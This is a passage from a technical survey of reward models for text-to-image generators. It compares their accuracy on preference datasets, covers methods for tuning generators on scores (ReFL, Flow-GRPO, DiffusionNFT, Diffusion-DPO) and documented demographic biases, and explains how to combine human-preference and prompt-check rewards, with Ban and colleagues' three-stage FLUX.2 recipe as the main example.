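The design also saves time when the generator being trained uses the same compressed form, because DiT-Reward can score the picture without converting it to pixels and back. Scoring then takes 54 milliseconds per picture, compared with 89 for HPSv3. If the picture arrives as pixels, DiT-Reward takes 154 milliseconds.

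### How accurate the scores are

The table gives the percentage of held-out votes that each model predicted correctly on four test sets.

| Model, per Ma and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not trained on votes | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
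| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 or 65.1 | 66.8 |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |

HPSv3 has two figures for Pick-a-Pic because Yang and colleagues got only 65.1% when they tested the released model with that dataset's official procedure. The test set affects scores more than most differences between models do, since HPSv3 scores 85% on one set and 67% on another. PickScore beats the other 2023 models by almost seven points on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset it was trained on, and by much less or not at all elsewhere. Teams that want to use a public reward model should therefore test it on a few hundred votes about their own kind of images.

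Reward models rank whole generators more reliably than single pictures, because averaging scores over many pictures cancels many of the individual errors. When Ma and colleagues averaged scores over 12,000 prompts for each of 11 generators, HPSv3's ranking correlated at 0.94 with people's ranking, and PickScore's at 0.81. Training benefits less from averaging because it compares a handful of pictures that one generator made for the same prompt, and these often differ only slightly.

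### Separate judgments for separate qualities

One image can look better than another but match the prompt less well, and an overall vote doesn't record that difference. Editing makes the problem worse, because most of an edited photograph is unchanged and a single score mostly reflects the background. *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems in a model that fills, extends or removes parts of a photograph. For each edit, annotators picked the best and worst of several candidates separately for text alignment, consistency with the surroundings, structure and aesthetics, so the same candidate could be best on text alignment and worst on consistency.

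The reward model is a single vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on these choices. It takes two images and a question that names the task and the quality being judged, such as whether the first image has better structure. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "yes". Each pair appears in both orders during training so that the model doesn't learn to favor whichever image comes first.

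| Accuracy (%), per Gong and colleagues | Filling | Extending | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alignment | 83.8 | 80.4 | |
| Consistency | 74.2 | 72.5 | |
| Structure | 74.6 | 74.3 | |
| Aesthetics | 72.1 | 71.1 | |
| Removal quality | | | 84.9 |

Votes are easier to predict on questions with a fairly definite answer, such as whether an object is gone, than on questions of taste. All these figures would probably be lower on random pairs, because the best and worst of a set are easier to tell apart than two typical candidates.

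In one study, 40 participants judged 69% of the tuned model's fills usable, compared with 52% for the best competing product. This compares finished systems, so much of the lead may come from the underlying generator. But people also rated the tuned model above its starting version in every task.

### What more votes buy

Ban and colleagues trained the largest reward model here on Arena votes, building it on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model. A special marker follows the prompt and the picture, and an added layer converts the network's internal state at that marker into a score. During training, they slightly varied each picture's brightness, contrast and color and added faint noise to make the score depend less on these superficial properties.

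Ban and colleagues give the number of vote pairs as about 5 million when describing the dataset and about 5.6 million when measuring the effect of its size, without explaining the difference. They judge the reward model by the generators trained with it and don't report its accuracy on held-out votes. To measure the effect of more votes, they saved the model at several points during its single pass through the data and tuned FLUX.2 with each saved version. In the table, the win rate is how often Gemini preferred the tuned generator's picture to the original's. The number of updates follows from their batch size of about 1,000 pairs.

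| Vote pairs, per Ban and colleagues | Reward model updates (approx.) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 0.611 |
| All (about 5.6 million) | 5,400 | 0.642 |

The first tenfold increase in votes added 7.0 percentage points, and the next 56-fold increase added only 3.5. At 9.4 seconds per vote, the 90,000 extra votes in the first step would take 235 hours, or about 34 hours per point gained. In the second step, each point would take about 4,100 hours. Only an operator that gets votes free from its users could justify the second step on these numbers.

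The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Each win rate comes from one training run, and its margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the results for 100,000 and 500,000 votes are indistinguishable. The version trained on 10,000 votes received only about ten updates and may have done poorly because it had barely started to learn. In that case, several passes over the same votes would have helped.

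All four runs also rewarded the generator for following the prompt, as judged by yes/no questions, so the votes didn't produce these gains alone. When the full Arena reward model was the only reward, the win rate was 0.507, roughly no improvement. Having more votes also didn't seem to make up for their age. In the same recipe, PickScore, trained on more than 500,000 choices made by 2023, gave a win rate of 0.581, lower than the Arena model reached with 100,000 votes. But PickScore also has a much smaller network, and GPT-5.4, the second AI judge, preferred the PickScore run to the one with all the Arena votes.

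### Training the generator on the score

There are four main ways to turn scores or votes into changes in the generator.

**ReFL**, introduced with ImageReward, trains an image generator using the gradient of a reward model's score. Because the reward model is a neural network, backpropagation can compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the score. The generator runs from noise to a randomly chosen late step, then predicts the finished picture directly. The reward model scores this prediction, and the gradient passes back through only that final step, because going back through every step would take too much memory. The earlier steps, which largely determine the layout, therefore get no direct signal. Gong and colleagues use a version in which the frozen original model makes a second picture from the same request, and the reward is the probability that the picture from the model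 being trained is better. Training stops raising this probability once it reaches a preset limit.

**Flow-GRPO**, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, needs only the value of the score. It adds a little randomness to each step toward the picture:

$$x_{\text{next}} = m_\theta(x, t) + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\; \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the partly finished picture at time $t$, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The mean $m_\theta$ includes a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. Each step now has a normal distribution with a known mean, so the software can compute the probability of the step it took. If the finished picture scores above the average for its group, training makes every step that led to it more likely.

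Sampling takes the most compute, so Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per picture in training and the normal 40 afterward. The training pictures were rougher but good enough to compare. When they trained on PickScore without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, image quality didn't drop, but the pictures became much less varied. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached a similarly high reward and maintained image quality.

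**DiffusionNFT** goes back to the way generators learn in the first place. In ordinary training, the software adds noise to a picture and the network predicts the velocity, which is the direction between picture and noise. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) does the same with pictures that the generator has just made, and uses the score to decide whether to move toward or away from each. With $v$ for the correct velocity, $v_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction of the model that made the picture, $v_\theta$ for the current prediction and $r$ for the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is

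$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1 - r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2$$

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta$$

With $\beta = 1$, the value that Ban and colleagues use, $v^+$ is the current prediction and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. For a single picture, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + (2r - 1)(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

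A reward of 0.5 leaves the prediction where it was, 0.8 moves it 60% of the way toward the picture, and 0.2 moves it equally far in the opposite direction. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which extends the method to another type of generator, points out that retraining only on the best pictures would discard the bad ones. DiffusionNFT needs no step probabilities or added randomness, and its developers report up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO.

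**Diffusion-DPO** skips the reward model and trains directly on a fixed set of voted pairs. Standard DPO needs the probability of each output, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model's pictures. The method substitutes the network's error at removing noise that the software has added to the picture. Let $e_w$ be this error on the preferred picture minus the frozen starting model's error on it, and $e_l$ the same for the rejected picture. The loss is then roughly

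$$-\log \sigma\big(-c\,(e_w - e_l)\big)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Training lowers the error on preferred pictures relative to rejected ones.

| Method | What it needs | Can it use a program's check? |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | A reward model that supplies gradients | Only if the check is differentiable |
| Flow-GRPO | One number per new picture | Yes |
| DiffusionNFT | One number per new picture | Yes |
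| Diffusion-DPO | A fixed set of pairs | Only to pick the winner of each pair |

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT are the better choices for a team that wants to add an object count or a text reader to the human score, because such checks usually have thresholds and supply no useful gradient. DiffusionNFT looks like the better default for saving compute. ReFL suits a team whose rewards are all neural networks, and Gong and colleagues argue that it converges faster than group-relative training because it follows the reward's gradient directly. Diffusion-DPO is the simplest to run for a team that has preference pairs but lacks the compute to generate images during training, though it will probably gain less. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO outperformed a DPO method by a large margin on the same type of generator, even when the DPO method also used fresh samples.

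The choice of reward model can matter as much as the method. Yang and colleagues tuned the same generator with Flow-GRPO under matched settings, once using HPSv3 as the reward model and once using DiT-Reward. GPT-5's ratings, averaged over 18 checkpoints, were 7.18 out of 10 with HPSv3 and 7.41 with DiT-Reward, compared with 7.29 for the untuned generator. Gemini rated both tuned versions above the original, again with DiT-Reward ahead. The two reward models differ by less than one point in accuracy on HPDv3, so held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of their usefulness in training.

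### Whose taste the score reflects

A reward model learns the average taste of its voters and can't distinguish a better picture from a picture of something they like. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank pictures of faces that were presented as all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people ranked the faces they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image fidelity. The effect was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference.

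Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how reward model scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52), but ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). ImageReward's annotators were instructed to judge prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, while the instructions for the other datasets mentioned personal or aesthetic preference. This wording, which is easy to change, may explain part of the difference.

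Such a bias can also distort a leaderboard. In a contest simulated from the participants' rankings, attractive generated faces finished 124 rating points ahead of less attractive real photographs, enough to win about 67% of the time. In a second contest, where the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. The two leads aren't directly comparable, however, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first contest and 10 in the second.

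The race and gender of the people pictured also affect the scores. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the generators unchanged and adjusted the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. For prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", they began with noise that produced a person who wasn't White. After the adjustment, a classifier labeled the person White in 89% of cases with HPS and 76% with ImageReward, compared with 36% with plain CLIP. In a separate test, optimizing for PickScore raised the share of sexualized pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

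The classifier was based on CLIP, and ordinary tuning may shift pictures less than a direct search for high-scoring noise. But HPS also started from CLIP, so the much larger shift suggests that the votes, or the pictures people voted on, added to the bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), which Abdel Magid and colleagues cite, found gender and racial preferences in the datasets behind HPS and PickScore.

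*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) offers another explanation for some results of this kind. It reports that common scorers penalize changes to the original pixels in either direction, so a lower score for an edited skin tone may result from the editing rather than the skin tone. This is a good reason to distrust tests that edit photographs in only one direction. It doesn't explain the results for attractive faces, because those edits went both ways and a symmetrical penalty would produce no correlation. It also doesn't explain the shifts that came from changing the noise, which involved no edited photographs.

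A developer can easily check for such drift by generating pictures before and after tuning, using prompts that mention an occupation but no race or gender, and comparing who appears in them.

### Learning written rules from votes

Overall scores also respond weakly to details of the prompt. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, give the example of a prompt for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person nobody had asked for, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Their alternative is to learn a short list of written rules from votes and have a vision-language model check each picture against them. The score is a weighted sum:

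$$R(x, y) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x, y)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether picture $y$ satisfies rule $j$ for prompt $x$, and $w_j$ is the rule's weight. The method finds both the rules and the weights:

1. Gemini examines 256 voted pairs, explains why people preferred one picture in each, and turns the explanations into general rules.
2. The judge scores every picture on every rule.
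3. A regression fits the weights to the votes with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$. The penalty drives the weights of redundant or useless rules to zero, and the method keeps only the rules with the largest positive weights.
4. Gemini examines pairs that the current rules rank incorrectly and proposes new rules for what they miss. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

Suppose a rule about the number of objects has weight 2 and one about lighting has weight 1. A dull picture with the right count might get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of following the two rules, for a score of 2.2. A beautiful picture with the wrong count might get 0.2 and 0.9, for a score of 1.3. A developer can see from the weights and probabilities why the first picture scores higher.

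On MMRB2, a set of preference comparisons that neither model was trained on, an 8-billion-parameter judge with these rules agreed with people 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 agreed with people 74.0% of the time and the judge 63.9%. Training on a million votes therefore still helps when the new images resemble the training images.

The rules also worked better as a training reward. Kao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and tested it on TIIF and UniGenBench++, two benchmarks that measure how well images follow prompts.

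| Reward, per Kao and colleagues | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules from PickScore's data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

Training with the reward model HPSv3 made the generator worse on UniGenBench++, while training with the rules improved it on every test. In a study, 30 annotators choosing among four images picked the one from the rule-trained generator 44.8% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but the study covered only 20 prompts.

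The small number of votes is somewhat misleading, because the method also relies on the judge's own training and on an existing reward model to help pick its 256 pairs. The same list of rules applies to every prompt, so it can include a general rule about whether the objects are in the right places, but not a question about whether the hat is behind the snowball. Ban and colleagues write such questions for each prompt, which takes more preparation but checks the details directly.

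## Joining the two signals in one training objective

Training methods such as Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT need one number for each picture. A developer who has both a preference score and a check score must combine them, and the formula can determine which picture the training reinforces.

Suppose a generator makes four pictures for the same prompt. A preference model scores them on an open-ended scale, and a checker measures the share of the prompt's requirements that each picture meets. Picture A looks best but misses much of the prompt, B follows the prompt but looks plain, C does fairly well on both, and D is ugly.

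| Picture | Preference | Check | Raw sum | Standardized sum | With a veto on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

Adding the raw scores ranks A first, because the preference scores span six points and the check scores only half a point. Standardizing each signal (subtracting its mean over the four pictures and dividing by its standard deviation) ranks C first. The last column shows the case where a detector has found a known fault in C, such as garbled lettering, so the formula cancels C's positive preference score and B ranks first.

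### Weights and scales

The usual design is a weighted sum of the preference score $p$ and the check score $c$:

$$R = w_p\, p + w_c\, c$$

A weighted sum works with any training method that accepts a single number. But the weights have to both convert between two scales and reflect how much the developer cares about each signal. In the example, the preference scores are about 12 times as spread out as the check scores, so a check weight of 12 would give the two equal influence. For another prompt the ratio might be 3 or 40, and it can change as the generator improves.

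Standardizing takes care of the conversion:

$$A = w_p\, \frac{p - \mu_p}{\sigma_p} + w_c\, \frac{c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

With the preference weight at 1, C ranks first in the example for any check weight between 0.42 and 1.67. A ranks first below that range and B above it. The developer still has to choose the weight, but a given weight now has roughly the same effect for every prompt.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to standardize the signals separately. Ordinary group-relative training adds the rewards and then standardizes the sum, which discards information. For example, with two outputs and two pass/fail checks, if one output fails both checks, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other passes one or both. GDPO standardizes each check before adding, so the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41 when the other output passes both. It then standardizes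 the total over the whole batch to keep it from growing as the developer adds rewards.

When language models were trained to call tools, GDPO scored higher than the ordinary method on both correctness and format. On AIME, a mathematics contest, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% while keeping more answers within a length limit. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar benefit for image generation. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev on either preference or faithfulness to the prompt alone lowered its score on the other. Training on both rewards, standardized separately, raised both scores, and faithfulness rose more than when it was the only reward.

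Standardizing each signal before adding them doesn't help when the two signals exactly oppose each other. If three outputs score 1, 1, 0 on one check and 0, 0, 1 on another, the standardized scores cancel and the model learns nothing, just as it would from the plain sum. With only two outputs per input, as in the REINFORCE setup of Pinto and colleagues, the scores cancel whenever the signals rank the two outputs differently, because standardizing keeps which output scored higher on each signal but discards the size of the gap.

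Standardizing within one prompt's outputs can also magnify trivial differences. If four pictures have check scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last gets a standardized score of 1.73. Ban and colleagues avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch of 1,152 pictures. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.2, the last picture's lead over the average of the four is only about 0.04 standard deviations.

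### Making one signal depend on the other

A weighted sum always lets a high enough score on one signal make up for a low score on the other. A developer may want to rule that out for some faults. Pronesti and colleagues worked out when a weighted sum of a pass/fail check and a preference score guarantees that a correct output scores higher than every incorrect one. The check's weight has to exceed the preference weight times the range of the preference scores. With a range of six points, as in the example, and weights that add up to 1, the check's weight would have to be more than 0.86.

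Standardizing the two signals separately doesn't guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Suppose three answers pass the automatic check, with preference scores of 0, 5 and 5, and one fails with a preference score of 10. If the two standardized signals are added with equal weights, the failing answer gets −0.32 and the passing answer with a preference score of 0 gets −0.84, so training would favor a wrong answer over a correct one.

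The remedy in *G3PO* is to rank the outputs by the check and use preference only to order outputs with the same check result. The advantage depends on the rank $\rho$ among $G$ outputs:

$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\, \frac{4}{G - 1}$$

If a check score of 0.75 counts as a pass in the example, the outputs rank C, B, A, D, with advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. C and B both pass, so preference decides their order and puts C first. Preference also provides a training signal when all the outputs pass or all fail, which a pass/fail check can't do alone.

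Pronesti and colleagues tested this on text, using a learned scorer of reasoning steps for the preference signal. Their method averaged 65.2% accuracy on medical questions, compared with 62.7% for the check alone, and also beat tuned weighted sums and GDPO. Using it for boxes or masks requires a pass mark, because IoU is continuous and exact ties are rare, so preference scores would rarely affect a ranking by raw IoU. With a pass mark of 0.5, IoUs of 0.51 and 0.95 would count as equally correct, and the preference scores would determine which ranks higher.

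A softer version, which Liu and colleagues recommend when one reward is much easier to raise than another, pays the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$R = c + \begin{cases} p & \text{if } c \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They found that this condition reliably stopped a model from pursuing the easy reward, while large weights didn't. Image generators may face the same problem, since making a picture more vivid is probably easier than getting the number of objects right. But the formula only works if zero is a bad score. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so a picture that passes the check with a preference score of −2 could rank below one that fails and gets zero. The developer would first have to shift the scores so that they are all positive.

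### Votes, checklists and a veto in one recipe

Ban and colleagues ran the most complete test of these designs in vision, using the image generator FLUX.2-dev. They combined the reward model trained on Arena votes with several AI-judged checks and built the training recipe in three stages.

Stage 1 uses three scores. The preference score comes from the Arena model. The faithfulness score is the share of questions about requested content that an AI judge answers "yes". A Gemini model wrote these questions for 10,000 prompts before training began, and made some depend on others. If a picture contains no skulls, the question of whether the skulls are tiny counts as failed without being sent to the judge. The constraint score covers content that should be absent, with questions such as whether the background is plain white.

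The constraint score is there because preference and faithfulness together tend to produce clutter. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on those two scores also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because this made the toy easier to recognize. Applying the constraint score to every prompt caused the opposite problem, stripping one picture's background to flat white. Ban and colleagues therefore apply it only to prompts that their AI classifier labels as strict and not open to additions, about 31% of the total:

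$$R = z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}$$

Each $z$ is a standardized score, and $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. All the weights are 1, and the researchers didn't tune them.

The researchers then convert this total to DiffusionNFT's scale of 0 to 1. A picture whose total is one standard deviation above the average for its prompt gets 0.6, and the reward reaches 1 only at five standard deviations above the average. At 0.6, the target for the generator's prediction moves a fifth of the way toward that picture, so no single picture has a large effect.

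For stage 2, the researchers examined 205 failures of the best stage 1 model and found two recurring faults. Some pictures contained unrequested, garbled text, such as random strings on a napkin. Others looked too much like photographs when the prompt named a different style, such as that of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow.

The researchers wrote a detector question for each fault. The lettering question needs only the new picture. The style question compares it with a picture that the original model made from the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from one image whether a style has become too photographic. Each detector applies only where the fault conflicts with the request. If $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the preference score becomes

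$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v \max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$$

The veto sets a positive preference score to 0 and leaves a negative one unchanged. A picture without faults gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. The veto is mild because a garbled picture with a high preference score drops only to 0, the batch average, and can still outrank a clean picture with a below-average score.

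Stage 3 trains nothing. Both earlier stages had adjusted only a small set of weights added to the frozen generator, and Ban and colleagues averaged the two sets:

$$\Delta\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta_2$$

The next table gives the share of comparisons that each version won against the original FLUX.2-dev. The first two columns use 1,000 prompts from Arena users, with a different AI judge for each column. The last column uses 791 prompts from the MMRB2 benchmark.

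| Training reward, per Ban and colleagues | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | MMRB2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.527 |
| Faithfulness alone | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.336 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.556 |
| Those two, with constraint on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| Stage 1, constraint on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Stage 1 with detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
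| Stage 2, detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| Stage 3, averaged weights | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.601 |

Training on preference or faithfulness alone produced no clear improvement, but training on both produced a model that beat the original on both sets of prompts, according to both judges. This is the best evidence in image generation that combining the two kinds of signal can work better than using either one.

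The evidence for the finer details of the method is weaker. Limiting the constraint score to strict prompts added 3.7 percentage points with Gemini but less than one with GPT-5.4. On the MMRB2 prompts, stage 1 scored less than a point higher than the version without a constraint score, although applying the constraint to every prompt clearly hurt performance there.

Using the detectors as a veto gave a much higher win rate than adding them as a reward, 0.635 against 0.526. But the veto didn't beat stage 1, which had no detectors, so its advantage came mainly from avoiding the damage done by the added reward. The win rate with the veto fell from 0.635 to 0.559 when the detectors were no longer limited to suitable prompts. With the public reward model PickScore in place of the Arena model, this limit made almost no difference according to Gemini.

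The detectors may have contributed more through the averaging. Stage 1 clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and stage 2 on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Stage 2 won more often through faithfulness and clean lettering, and stage 1 through composition and style. The averaged model won 56% of the comparisons on prompts that only stage 1 lost, and 40% on those that only stage 2 lost. Averaging two checkpoints from the same stage 2 run gave 0.644, which isn't clearly different from 0.660. With PickScore the gap was larger, 0.561 against 0.626.

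### How firm these results are

Every figure in the table comes from one training run per recipe. Ban and colleagues saved each run at five points and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the same 1,000 Arena prompts used for the final score. This probably inflates all the win rates a little and makes differences of two or three points hard to interpret. They did not use the MMRB2 prompts to choose checkpoints, and the gains on those prompts are smaller.

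In blind votes on Arena, people confirmed the main result by preferring the tuned model to the original. The rating rose from 1133 for the original to 1190 after stage 1 and 1202 after stage 3. The original and final ratings have margins of about 13 points, so the votes don't establish that stage 3 improved on stage 1. Ban and colleagues didn't enter the models trained on preference alone or faithfulness alone, so only AI judges have compared those models with the one trained on both.

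The recipe also worked on a second generator, Ideogram 4, which was already better than the tuned FLUX.2 before this training. Training on preference alone cut the win rate to 0.266 according to Gemini, and adding faithfulness raised it only to 0.401. The full stage 1 reward raised it to 0.553. The model's Arena rating rose from 1204 to 1224.

The checks are better described as rubric rewards, though they count as automatic under some definitions. They resemble a task reward in cost and speed, because the developers fix the questions in advance and no person takes part during training. But a neural network answers the questions, and a picture can fool it in a way that it can't fool a formula for IoU. This judge is also built on Qwen3.6-27B, the network that the Arena reward model started from, so the two may make the same mistakes and be less independent than a vote and a measurement would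 be.

The nearest thing to a conventional automatic check in this work is the lettering reward that Ban and colleagues added for Ideogram 4. A vision-language model transcribes the text in the picture without seeing the prompt, and a program compares the transcription with each requested phrase:

$$0.5 \times \text{exact match} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{share of words found}$$

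If a sign should read "OPEN DAILY" but reads "OPEN DALY", there is no exact match, half the words are right, and the similarity is 0.9, so the reward is 0.37. The transcriber isn't given the intended text, so that text can't bias it toward accepting a near miss, as it might bias a judge asked "Does the sign say OPEN DAILY?"

### Fixed weights in other image generators

Most other recipes use a weighted sum. *MammothModa2* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a model that interprets and generates images and is trained on a weighted mix of six kinds of score. They include HPSv3 for human preference, an aesthetic score, a text reader, the object checks of GenEval and two vision-language judges. For edited pictures, the judge grades from 0 to 5, and the reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 40% to a 3 and 60% to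 a 4, the reward is 3.6. This produces fewer uninformative ties than whole-number grades would.

The finished model scored 0.87 on GenEval overall but only 0.63 on its counting questions, even though GenEval checks were part of the reward. Qwen-Image, which has a similar overall score, reached 0.89 on counting. The reward weights may not have caused the low counting score, but the result shows why a developer should check each component separately after training on a sum of rewards.

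Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, join a rule to a measure of resemblance instead of to a preference score:

$$R = \lambda\, R_{\text{rule}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{sim}(\text{picture}, \text{reference})$$

Here $R_{\text{rule}}$ can be a text reader's score. CLIP measures the similarity to eight reference pictures per prompt, made by the stronger generator Qwen-Image. People preferred the look of the resulting pictures over that of pictures from Flow-GRPO trained on the text reader's score 85.3% of the time. The similarity term therefore seems to protect qualities that a text reader can't measure. But it also pulls the generator toward Qwen-Image's style, whether or not people like that style.

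Mao and colleagues retrain their preference reward model when the generator's images start to score higher on average than the reference images, so that it learns to tell the two apart. This can stop the generator from exploiting a fixed flaw in the reward model. But the retraining uses no new human votes, so with each update the score may reflect human preference less and similarity to the references more.

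In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) object to such mixtures because their hand-tuned weights can fail when the prompts change. They instead have an AI model write ten yes/no criteria for each prompt, on matters such as object counts, lettering and realism, and the reward is the share of criteria that the picture meets. On a generator built from the language model Phi-3, this raised the GenEval score from 0.76 to 0.85. Training with a published mixture of rewards reached 0.81, and training with the preference model HPSv2 reached 0.80.

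This still involves weights. If seven of the ten criteria concern content and one concerns realism, content has seven times the influence. The GenEval scores also leave out appearance. A developer can read the list of criteria and change it, which is a practical advantage.

### Pareto methods, alternating stages and averaged models

Some methods are designed to work without a chosen weight. One picture *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto frontier. In the example at the start of this section, B and C both dominate D, while A, B and C are on the frontier. Pareto dominance therefore gives a reason to discourage D but not to prefer C to A, so a developer who finds A unacceptable still needs a weight or a veto.

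*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They argue that a single target for all prompts invites reward hacking, because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The method first makes 50 pictures for each prompt and keeps the scores of those on the frontier. Training then moves the scores of new pictures toward that frontier using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance. GPT-4o periodically checks the pictures and removes any reward that appears to be causing damage. After that, the best pictures made during training set the target.

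Ba and colleagues started with four learned scorers and dropped the two weak ones. With their method, 48% of pictures beat the original model's on both remaining scores, compared with 30% for the best of four weighted sums. Only 17% beat the original model's on all four scores, compared with 13% for the best weighted sum. Ten annotators preferred the method's pictures to those from a weighted sum 80% of the time, but to those from training on one strong scorer alone only 61% of the time. The weighted sums kept all four scorers, so much of the method's advantage over them may come from dropping the weak ones. The method also needs gradients from every reward, so it can't use most program checks.

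Alternating between rewards avoids the problem of their different scales, because each stage needs only its own signal, but a later stage may undo an earlier one. The recipe released with DiffusionNFT has five stages of 30 steps. All of them use learned scores for preference and prompt match, and two also add object checks or a text reader on suitable prompts. When Ban and colleagues ran this recipe on FLUX.2-dev, the trained model won only 29% of comparisons with the original. The DiffusionNFT recipe used older reward models than their own, so this result reflects the recipe as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of alternation. DeepSeek used a more cautious version of the same idea, adding preference rewards only near the end of training.

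Another option is to train a separate model on each reward and average their weights afterward. The developer can then change the balance between rewards without retraining. In experiments by Ba and colleagues, an equal average of four single-reward models beat the original on all four scores for 11% of pictures, slightly below the 13% for an equally weighted sum of the rewards. Averaging worked better for Ban and colleagues, who used two models already trained on combined rewards. Averaging may be safer in that case, since each model starts out reasonably balanced and averaging only needs to even out the differences.

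### Human corrections to a hand-written reward

None of the image generators above was trained on both a conventional measurement, such as IoU, and human votes on the same output. Robotics has a closer precedent, because engineers there often have a rough reward formula for the task and want people to correct it.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the formula fixed and learn only a correction. Written for an output $y$ to an input $x$, with $T$ for the formula's score and $h$ for the learned correction, the reward is

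$$R(x,y) = T(x,y) + h\big(x, y, T(x,y)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss trains the correction $h$ so that the sum of the formula's score and $h$ predicts people's choices. Suppose the formula scores one output at 2.0 and another at 1.5, but people choose the second 73% of the time. The second output's total must then be one point higher than the first's, so the correction must favor the second output by 1.5 points. Where the formula's scores already match people's choices, the correction can stay near zero, which is why the method needs few votes.

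In one test, five volunteers answered 400 questions about which of two short clips showed a simulated robot doing a better job of opening a window. The automatic reward was based only on the distance from the robot's hand to the object. With both signals combined, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from human votes.

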